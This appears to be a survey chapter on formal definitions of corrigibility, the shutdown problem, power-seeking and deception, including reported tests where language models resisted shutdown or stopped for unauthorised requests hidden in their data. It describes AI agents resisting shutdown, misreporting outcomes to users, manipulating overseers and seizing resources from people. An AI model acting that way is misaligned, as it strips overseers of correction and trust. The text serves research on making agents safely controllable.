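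One can test for instructability without looking inside the system or assuming that it maximises anything. Intent is harder to determine. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a Q-learning system acting in an environment with two time steps. If one treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, it has an incentive to control the state that its action leads to. But one can also treat only the part that picks the action with the highest predicted reward as the agent. Its effect on the later state is then a side effect, although the system and its behaviour are the same. A definition of corrigibility based on intent would have to specify which description to use.

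### What remains outside

Soares and colleagues set four criteria for corrigibility in 2015. Instructability covers shutdown, but not other changes that people might want to make to an agent. It covers repair and successors to the extent that shutdown depends on them. If the shutdown button is broken or the agent's helpers keep running, a request does not lead to shutdown, so the agent is not obedient.

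Instructability implies little about honesty. Carey and Everitt point out that an instructable agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since people would still be better off keeping it running. But they argue that an instructable agent cannot avoid shutdown by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information.

That seems too strong, because vigilance depends only on what the human should expect on average, given what they can see. Suppose an agent's work is worth 1 to its user nine times in ten and −5 the other time. The agent knows in advance which it will be, but always reports that all is well. The user should expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so they have no reason to request shutdown and count as vigilant. If the agent is also obedient and shutting it down is harmless, it is instructable. If the agent had been honest, the user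 would have stopped it in the bad cases and averaged 0.9.

An instructable AI doesn't have to be useful either. The chatbot that always shuts down is instructable, but it never does its normal task, as the formal conditions of Soares and colleagues require. In the earlier paper on errors in value learning, Carey described an AI whose reward for shutting down was so large that it shut down even when its goals were correct. Carey treated this as a failure because the AI was worth nothing to the human, but the AI would count as instructable.

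In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent need not benefit people, while Carey and Everitt prove that an instructable agent does. The two results are compatible because Nayebi's version of corrigibility leaves out vigilance and caution. Once Nayebi assumes both, the benefit follows from Carey and Everitt's result. However, Nayebi assumes the human is already vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt make the agent responsible for the human's vigilance.

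Thorstad's narrower definition requires only that a system obey shutdown requests and not try to prevent them. It neither implies instructability nor follows from it. A chatbot might charm a user into staying in a conversation that the user enjoys but was about to end out of politeness. The chatbot has tried to prevent a shutdown request, but it can still be instructable because the user gains by staying. An obedient chatbot with a distracted user can meet Thorstad's definition but fail to ensure the user's vigilance, which instructability requires.

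Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use a definition based on time. In one version, an agent is safe if it can be expected to reach a shutdown state within a given number of steps. They describe instructability as stronger, because their definition allows an agent to resist for a while or manipulate people, as long as it shuts down later. But instructability does not imply their definition, because an instructable agent can run forever if nobody asks it to stop.

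Gunter and colleagues' definition supports a guarantee that Carey and Everitt's theorems do not provide. Suppose every policy within some distance of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that distance of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps. The guarantee does not cover an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and an agent that used to shut down may then never do so.

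## Whether an agent can be both goal-directed and corrigible

An agent that always shuts down satisfies many definitions of corrigibility but never does any work. It is harder to design an agent that pursues a goal competently and still leaves people in control of the off-switch. Under some ordinary assumptions about rational choice, such agents are rare or impossible, and each proposed solution either drops one of these assumptions or changes the agent's goals.

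### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The earlier example of an agent that deceived its programmers shows the incentive to interfere. An agent gains by making a press less likely if it values work more than shutdown, and by making a press more likely if it values shutdown more.

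Thornley's first theorem extends this result to agents that have no numerical utilities. It has six premises:

- *Menu independence.* The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Backward induction.* It predicts what would follow each action at the next step, and judges the actions by those predictions.
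- *Indifference to button manipulation.* It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what else happens.
- *Indifference to equal swaps.* Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
- *Better chances.* It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

In Thornley's setting, the agent's three options change only the probability that the shutdown button is pressed. Since the agent does not mind tampering itself, it chooses the option most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers. It will prevent a press if it prefers to stay on and cause one if it prefers to be off.

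Such an agent can still be obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense, because a press in this setting always shuts it down. But it violates Thornley's condition that an agent must not try to prevent or cause a press.

The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why such agents are rare if their preferences are *complete*, meaning that any two prospects are either ranked or exactly equal in value. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefer more facts in a life of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can be indifferent about at most 6, because adding a fact to either life in an equal pair makes the agent prefer that life.

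The third theorem concerns how much an agent would sacrifice to control the button. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down tonight and running tomorrow without discovering anything. It will give up today's 50 facts to avoid being shut down tonight. More patient agents will give up more. Nayebi's guarantee for longer tasks is similarly limited, because it covers only very short-sighted agents.

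The obvious remedy is to drop the fourth premise by training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its aversion might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large reward.

### Turner's conflict with expected utility

Alexander Turner found a similar conflict for corrections of any kind. It involves the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

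In Turner's example, an agent ends up in room A, B or C, and its reward depends only on the room. People plan to redirect it to a room of their choice, but it can first disable their ability to redirect it and then go wherever it likes. No reward function makes the agent strictly prefer being sent to A and also strictly prefer being sent to B, because it would have to value each room more than the other. If all the rooms give the same reward, the agent has no reason to resist, but it also has no goal.

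The reward could also depend on whether people have corrected the agent. If being corrected always earns more, the agent will never disable the correction mechanism, but it will manipulate people into correcting it when they had no plans to. *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, an online discussion of the argument, includes a proposal to make being corrected and not being corrected exactly equal in value, as utility indifference does. Turner replies that manipulation would then still be among the agent's best options.

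Another commenter objects that the proof covers only utility functions that score the final state. A utility function that scores the agent's actions could penalise disabling the mechanism. The objection is correct, but definitions of goal-directedness such as MEG exclude utility functions over actions. The conflict therefore comes from the axioms together with a restriction on goals that keeps goal-directedness from being trivial.

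### Incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent prefers five coins to four in lives of equal length, but has no preference between a short life and a long one, whatever each contains. Thornley defines lacking a preference between two options as choosing between them at random.

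That might suggest that the agent would resist shutdown half the time. But a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so its real choices only change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley assumes that it will not pay to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. For example, a paperclip-making agent could face this choice:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if it runs on | Chance of running on | Expected paperclips |
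|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares the options separately for each length, finds that resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip at either length, and allows shutdown. Thornley calls this *neutrality* and proves that a neutral agent never resists when resisting would leave it worse off at each length. It might still block a shutdown button by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it, so Thornley recommends several ways to shut the agent down.

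A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit an agent that has them. The agent might swap a long life with five coins for a short life, then swap the short life for a long life with four coins, losing a coin for nothing. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that such objections rely on substantive assumptions that may be false.

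*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences and requires an agent's preferences about outcomes to be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad compares POST-agents to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off if he hasn't paid, whether or not he goes to jail. The tax dodger's mistake is ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. A POST-agent likewise ignores that it could collect more coins by living longer. Thorstad calls the lost performance a *safety tax* and points out that it has no upper limit.

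Thornley replies to this kind of objection that the tax dodger reasons badly because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas a POST-agent has no such preference between lives of different lengths. Even if the agent's reasoning is sound, it can still perform poorly, as one of Thornley's own examples shows. An agent can earn a user 1 dollar honestly or steal 2. Its chance of continuing to run and earning another 100 dollars is 99% after honest work and 1% after theft. Honest work brings in 100 dollars on average and theft only 3, but the agent steals because theft pays a dollar more whether its life is short or long. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down, which it allows, and retraining it to dislike stealing.

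Investments raise a similar problem. An extended version of neutrality adds up the value of an option across the possible lengths, with weights that people fix in training. Suppose there are two possible lengths with equal weights, and the agent can either earn 1 dollar now or invest and earn 3 dollars later if it is still running. The agent invests, since the immediate dollar counts once for each length and 3 is more than 1 + 1. It still invests when early shutdown is 99% likely and investing earns only 3 cents on average. Thornley criticises Armstrong's indifferent agents for investing when they are about to be shut down, but a POST-agent makes the same mistake whenever its fixed weights are far from the real risk of shutdown.

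*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. It proves that no agent can robustly and coherently combine a weak form of indifference to shutdown with sane preferences between actions that leave the chance of shutdown the same.

Neutral agents can also gain by arranging in advance to resist shutdown only if their prospects turn out to be good, much as the indifferent agent built an arm to press its button after a bad coin toss. In Thornley's example, an agent has a one-half chance of being able to earn 3 dollars if people don't shut it down first. A robot that protects it from shutdown in that case raises its average earnings in a long life from 2.50 to 3.33 dollars. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs a dollar. With equal weights, the break-even cost is about 42 cents. For a 300-dollar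 prize, it would be about 42 dollars, so keeping such an agent safe becomes more expensive as its work becomes more valuable. Thornley expects agents to make these arrangements in the cheapest way, which people would probably notice.

### Scoring a neutral agent

To test whether definitions of goal-directedness count a neutral agent as goal-directed, suppose an agent chooses a short or long life at random and then always takes 2 coins instead of 1. If utility is the number of coins, the most random policy that earns as many coins on average makes each choice with the same probability as the agent. The average log probability this policy gives the agent's choices is ln ½ + ln 1 = −0.69. Guessing at both steps would give 2 ln ½ = −1.39. The agent's MEG is the difference, ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

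The general upper limit for two choices between two options is 2 ln 2, or 1.39. The agent scores half of that, although it never misses a coin. No policy could score higher for this goal, because the length of the life makes no difference to the number of coins. A MEG score should therefore be compared with the highest score possible for the same goal, not with the general limit.

The measures disagree more if the long life offers 4 or 2 coins. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its life. Thorstad reports this score from Cullen and colleagues' 2026 experiments on POST-agents.

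| Measure | Same coins in both lives | Twice as many in the long life |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1 | 1 |
| Capability-relative measure | 1 | 0.43 |
| MEG | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Highest possible MEG for this goal | 0.69 | 1.39 |

In the second case, MEG and the capability-relative measure penalise the agent for not choosing the long life, while usefulness does not. If utility is instead the share of available coins, MEG returns to 0.69. The measures disagree because MEG describes a goal with a single utility function, which has to rank short lives against long ones, and the agent has no such ranking. Under the adaptation test, only the agent's choice of coins counts as a decision, because the agent would change which coins it takes if someone moved them, but no change to the coins would affect its choice between a short and a long life.

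### Wanting shutdown, or yielding to a request

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier model by Martin and colleagues in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. An agent that knows its environment therefore seeks shutdown.

An agent whose goal is to be switched off is useful only if working is the easiest way to get switched off. Suppose each step lowers its utility by 1, and people promise to switch it off after a ten-step task. It will do the task unless it can get itself switched off in fewer steps, perhaps by frightening someone into pressing the button. This agent is goal-directed and can be perfectly obedient, but it breaks Thornley's rule against causing the button to be pressed, which Thorstad's definition does not include.

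Thorstad accepts Thornley's first theorem but doubts that it applies once someone has asked an agent to stop, because the request is evidence of danger. Suppose running is worth 10 if it goes well and −1,000 if it leads to catastrophe, and being off is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, running is worth about 9. If a request to stop raises that chance to 2%, running is worth about −10, and Thornley's theorem implies that the agent will try to get itself shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also intrinsically dislike ignoring a request, which would violate the premise that it doesn't mind manipulating the button.

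This argument works only if the agent cares about the catastrophe or about the people asking. A pure paperclip maker would learn nothing about the value of paperclips from a request, only that someone may interfere. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects agents to be so unconcerned with people needs to argue for it, and that Thornley's theorems do not provide that argument. That seems right, but it makes safety depend on the values the agent learned in training, which is what POST was meant to avoid. Deference based on beliefs has another weakness. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) points out that the payoffs in such models may not capture everything people want, so an agent that avoids shutdown to increase those payoffs may still be a concern.

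### Shutdown tests on language models

Schlatter and colleagues found that three 2025 models, out of thirteen tested, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Clearer instructions greatly reduced this resistance. Thorstad reports that an explicit instruction to comply lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The most emphatic wording lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that adding the reason for the shutdown also eliminated resistance in three models, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

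More recent models resist less often in other tests. In October 2026, *ShutdownMod*, which Thornley co-wrote, reported results for seven models in 63,000 trials. When the models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator, they failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in replayed sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model on any set, 11.7% on the second set of programming tasks. When the models could not check, Qwen's rate on that set rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%.

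How many of these failures count as disobedience depends on the definition. The next table applies three definitions: Carey and Everitt's obedience, Gunter and colleagues' requirement to shut down within a certain time, and Soares and colleagues' ban on attempts to resist.

| Response to a genuine request | Obedience | Time limit | No attempt to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the request is fake and continues | Fails | Fails if it runs too long | Passes |
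| Takes it as a deadline, finishes, then stops | Fails | Passes if quick enough | Passes |
| Confirms the request but puts the task first | Fails | Passes if quick enough | Fails |

The first two verdicts on obedience are based on defining the request as whatever the operator sends. If the request is instead defined as what the model understands, a model that misreads the message has not received a request and so has not disobeyed one. The same choice arises in deciding whether the weak-nosed mouse's input is the cheese or the smell. Deference from uncertainty is even more lenient, because a model that doubts the source of a request has less reason to trust the sender's judgement.

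The choice of definition can change the measured rate considerably. On the second set of tasks, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, while 27% prioritized the task or said it was nearly finished. Counting only that 27% as resistance would reduce the overall rate from 3.6% to about 1%. On the first set, more than half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, so classifying them by intent would require other evidence. The reasons models give may also not be their real ones.

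A model can also be too willing to stop. *ShutdownMod* tested each model with 32 unauthorised shutdown requests, hidden in data the model read during its work. The models had no way to check the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Qwen for none, although Gemini had complied with genuine requests far more often. Obedience requires an agent to stop for genuine requests and does not penalise it for stopping at others, so Gemini does better by that standard. Thornley's condition that an agent otherwise pursue its goals competently would count those 26 stops as failures.

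## Formal definitions of power and power-seeking

An agent that avoids shutdown keeps options it would otherwise lose, so it has more power in the everyday sense. To measure power exactly, one has to decide what counts as an option and how to compare sets of options. The two best-known measures, POWER and empowerment, are based on different choices.

### Average value and information

To find the POWER of a state, Turner and colleagues draw a reward function at random, work out how well an optimal agent could do from that state, and average over all the reward functions they might have drawn. In symbols,

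POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward, discounted by γ, that the agent can get starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, does not mention goals. It is a *channel capacity*: the largest number of bits that an agent's actions could convey to someone who sees only a later state. For *n* actions,

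empowerment = max I(*n* actions; state after *n* steps),

where I is mutual information and the maximum covers every way of choosing the actions at random. In the version described in *Empowerment* (2013), the agent's own sensors register the later state, so changes that it can't perceive don't count. The random choices that reach the maximum are only a device for scoring the state, and the agent may never behave that way. Turner's measure of corrigibility applies the same formula to people's influence over an agent.

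When actions have deterministic effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Noise lowers it. A mouse that can go left or right has 1 bit of empowerment on dry ground, but only 0.19 bits on ice that makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse stays where it ends up, and the reward on each side is uniform between 0 and 1, its POWER is 0.67 on dry ground, 0.58 on the ice, and 0.5 if it slips half the time and so has no control. The ice therefore removes about four-fifths of the mouse's empowerment but only half of the POWER it gains from control.

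### Two rooms and a dead end

Turner and colleagues illustrate POWER with a small environment. From the starting state, the agent can enter a left room, a right room or a dead end, and it can never come back. The dead end is a single state that represents shutdown. Each room has a top state and a bottom state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the bottom state, but if it moves to the top state, it must return to the bottom on the next step.

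Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the dead end gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent at the bottom of the right room can stay in the better of two states, whose reward averages 2/3. An agent at the bottom of the left room can reach the better state on the next step and every second step after that, but on the steps in between it is back at the bottom, where the reward averages 1/2. Discounting later steps by γ gives the formula in the table.

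| Position | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.5 | Empowerment, counting final states | Empowerment, counting paths of four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Bottom of left room | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Bottom of right room | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 bit | 4 bits |

The usual form of empowerment gives the two rooms the same value at every horizon. An agent in the left room can be in either state after any number of steps if it times its trip to the top correctly. It cannot stay at the top, but empowerment depends only on where the agent is on the last step.

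Counting whole paths instead of final states breaks the tie. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the definition extends to sequences of states, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) adopts such a version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Over four steps, the right room allows 16 paths and the left room only 8, because no path in the left room can include the top twice in a row. Counting paths ranks all three positions in the same order as POWER. The original disagreement came from treating the final state as the outcome, not from measuring information instead of value.

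In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give other cases where they think empowerment is a poor measure of an agent's control. In one, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. For example, suppose a mouse can step left or right from a central square but must then step back. Its empowerment at the central square is 1 bit for an odd number of steps and 0 bits for an even number. Its POWER there approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

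The appendix also compares two environments where the agent passes through a black state and later reaches a red one. In the first, the agent's choice of black state restricts which red state it can reach, while in the second it can choose the two independently. Empowerment is the same in both at every horizon. But if the leftmost black state and the rightmost red state each carry a reward of 1, only an agent in the second environment can collect both. Turner and colleagues accept that counting paths might fix these cases, but they think POWER suits Markov decision processes better.

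Some theorems connect information with reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions and over a long enough horizon, a variant called effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of a person's average reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts this result to justify using empowerment as a proxy for the power of language models. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that empowerment also gives a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a new reward function, if nothing is known about that function in advance. These results give only lower bounds, so two states with equal empowerment can still differ in POWER, as the two rooms do.

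### Why most reward functions favour options

The ranking in the table depends on drawing every state's reward from the same distribution. If the only possible reward function gives 1 for the dead end and 0 for everything else, the dead end has a POWER of 1 and both rooms have a POWER of 0. Any claim that the rooms generally have more POWER has to hold across distributions.

Turner and colleagues' argument for such a claim relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes the left room more valuable than the right one, swapping the rewards of the two left states with those of the two right states makes the right room more valuable, because an agent there can copy anything it could have done on the left. No two reward functions become the same function after this swap, so the functions that favour the left room can't outnumber those that favour the right.

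The right room is also better in some extra cases. If both top states are worth 1 and both bottom states are worth 0, an agent on the right can stay at the top and collect 1 on every step, while an agent on the left collects 1 only on every second step. Swapping the rooms' rewards changes nothing here, so the right room is still better after the swap.

Turner and colleagues describe the result as a vote among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. If a single reward of 1 can go to any of the environment's eight states, the right room gets two votes and the dead end gets one, with five ties. The right and left rooms get two votes each, because each room wins when the reward is inside it. The theorem guarantees that the right room gets at least as many votes as the left room, whatever the original distribution.

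The same argument applies to actions. At the start, going right is optimal for at least as many versions of a reward function as going left. If an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, the dead end is one of several places where it could settle, so settling elsewhere is optimal for most reward functions. In this sense, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

However, the option with more POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. In another of Turner and colleagues' environments, going north takes the agent to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which it can reach three final states. Going north-east takes it to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. Going north is still optimal for only a third of reward functions, because north-east is the shorter route to the two final states that both options can reach.

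POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Anyone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win by that standard, since some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. Under this variant, a state with two easily reached outcomes can give an agent more power than a state with three, if two of the three each depend on finding one particular action among an astronomical number. The order reverses as the agent learns how to reach those two outcomes.

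### Decisions that someone could redirect

These theorems cover only agents that act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a condition on how a system makes decisions. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as the reward function used in training, and produces behaviour. It is *retargetable* from one group of outcomes to another if a fixed reshuffling of the settings turns every setting that favours the first group into one that favours the second.

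One example is a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that maximises utility chooses death in two of them and fruit in the other four. More generally, if *n* reshufflings each turn every parameter setting that favours the smaller group of outcomes into one that favours the larger group, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger group as the smaller.

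The condition is very broad. It rules out a procedure that always picks death, but a procedure that ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random also meets it, because the possible outcomes include more kinds of fruit than of death. So a procedure can tend to end up with more options, as Turner and Tadepalli define this tendency, without having a goal or a plan.

Retargetability requires some competence if the options are hard to reach. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so nobody can retarget it by rewarding it for objects in other rooms. An algorithm that explores well can learn to stay or leave, depending on the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and will therefore produce agents that seek power for most parameter settings.

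The result also depends on whether the procedure's settings score actions or outcomes. At the start of the game, the player has five possible moves. Suppose only moving down avoids death. If rewards attach to the moves themselves, most settings favour one of the other four, and the player dies. If rewards attach to what the player eventually sees, most settings favour moving down, because survival lets the player reach many more screens.

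### Options that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power by the options open to an agent, without averaging over goals. In a decision tree, each strategy leads to a *lottery*, a probability for every final outcome. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider set of lotteries. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider" and asks what an agent with random goals would choose. The goals can come from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and assigns probability zero to valuing every outcome equally.

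| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | An agent with random goals chooses X over Y |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | More often than not |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries lie strictly inside the set that X offers | Almost surely |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More often than not |

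Inclusion does not rank any of the positions in Turner and colleagues' environment, because none of them leads to the others' states. Permuted inclusion ranks both rooms above the dead end. It ranks the rooms equally if an outcome is a final state, and the right room higher if an outcome is a whole path, as the two versions of empowerment do.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they are hard to rank. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

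| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out an outcome | Expected utility of boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of random agents under every permitted distribution. The proof uses cases where an agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best.

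Averaging value over goals, as POWER does, would give every option a number, but only after someone chooses a distribution over goals. With independent uniform utilities, both options here score exactly 0.6. Under other distributions, either option can score higher, even if the distribution treats all outcomes alike. This limit is more serious than the example of a reward only for the dead end, because one could dismiss that example as a biased choice of goal.

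The problem is smaller for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because almost any goal would make that power attractive. Nearly absolute power here means the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney concludes that arguments from power-seeking predict more about an agent that could dominate the world than about one with many rivals, for which pursuing power is risky and closes off other options.

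### Power as resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that treats power as something an agent can take. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent allocates resources among them, which determine what it can do in each. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. Extra resources can only add to the agent's possible actions, so a position with more resources offers at least as much power in Tarsney's sense of inclusion.

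The theorems concern a region that the agent doesn't care about, such as the one where people live. Suppose the agent can carry out a plan there that returns every resource it uses and yields some more. If those extra resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

In the toy version, regions consist of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts with four 0s, and the human region also has four bits. Using only its own region, the agent can burn two bits and convert the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four human bits, it can convert all four of its own, for a utility of 4. A more general theorem shows that the agent will still take something from the human region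 if the most utility it could lose by changing that region is less than 2.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the suggestion that powerful AI systems would trade with people or ignore them. In the model, an agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by using force, and it ignores a region only if taking the resources there would gain it nothing overall. Richer resources elsewhere don't protect the region, because the agent can take both.

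### Whether this is the power to disempower people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not support the conclusion people often draw from them. Power would help an agent achieve many goals, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and so would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught.

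On this view, POWER measures the wrong thing, because an agent with more of it is better placed to achieve a range of goals, which might include helping humanity or saving the whales. Evidence that agents avoid shutdown also doesn't suggest that an agent is likely to try to disempower people, only that one already trying to do so would resist being stopped.

The best reply combines two of the other definitions. Tarsney points out that agents need not compete for power. If several friends ordering a pizza would each accept anyone's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent can be sure of its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show how this could happen without hostility, since an agent that is indifferent to the human region takes its resources simply because they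 are useful.

This reply connects power as the theorems define it to the kind of power that worries people, but only for an agent with incompatible goals, little concern for people and the means to overpower them easily. The theorem for agents that care somewhat about the human region no longer guarantees that they will interfere if they care enough. How much a real system would care depends on its training, and Thorstad thinks this is the weakest part of the argument.

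One of Thorstad's two further objections to the way Turner and colleagues count goals replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by giving them access to Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what it wants.

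*The Geometry of Empowerment* partly addresses the counting problem by scaling its distribution of rewards so that splitting a state into smaller ones leaves the distribution of returns unchanged. This removes the effect of describing one state in more detail, but it doesn't deal with Dreamland, where the agent can choose which state to visit.

The other objection is that reshuffling an agent's values doesn't show what values it could easily have had. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not come close to having those numbers reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the reshufflings that favour crime without making crime more likely. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that designers try to choose good reward functions, but add that functions without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

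Thorstad expects capable systems to learn much better values than ones drawn at random. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an outdated model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave moral reasons. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) answers a similar argument by distinguishing knowledge from motivation, since a system may know exactly what people want and still pursue something else. A refusal in conversation is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do with access to real resources.

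## Formal definitions of deception

A corrigible agent must not deceive its overseers, so a full definition of corrigibility needs a definition of deception. Some definitions of deception depend on the signaller's intention, some on the signaller's gain, and others on the listener's loss.

### Deception with intention

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues also use. A signaller deceives a target if (1) the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, (2) the target believes something false, and (3) the signaller does not believe it.

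Ward and colleagues define belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently if the outcome had been guaranteed whatever it did.

Their main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and knows whether it is strong. It defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this and decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gains 2 if the enemy does not attack, and it separately gains 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy would attack only if the army retreated.

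When the army is weak, the enemy falsely believes it is strong, because it holds off but would have attacked had it known the truth. The army doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend either way. To show that it also intends to prevent an attack, one can use a more exact test from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent following policy π intends an outcome if, for some alternative policy π′,

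value of π ≤ value of π′ with the outcome guaranteed,

and no smaller guarantee would be enough. Always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Retreating when weak is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but it would be worth 3 if the enemy were certain to hold off. Side effects fail this test. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, and destroys a neighbour's car, would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

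The second clause of the definition of deception does not require the signaller to have caused the false belief. Suppose a buyer wrongly thinks a house has a new roof and would not buy it otherwise. The seller knows the roof is old, says nothing about it, and secures the sale by lowering the price. All three clauses hold, although the seller did nothing to create the buyer's mistake.

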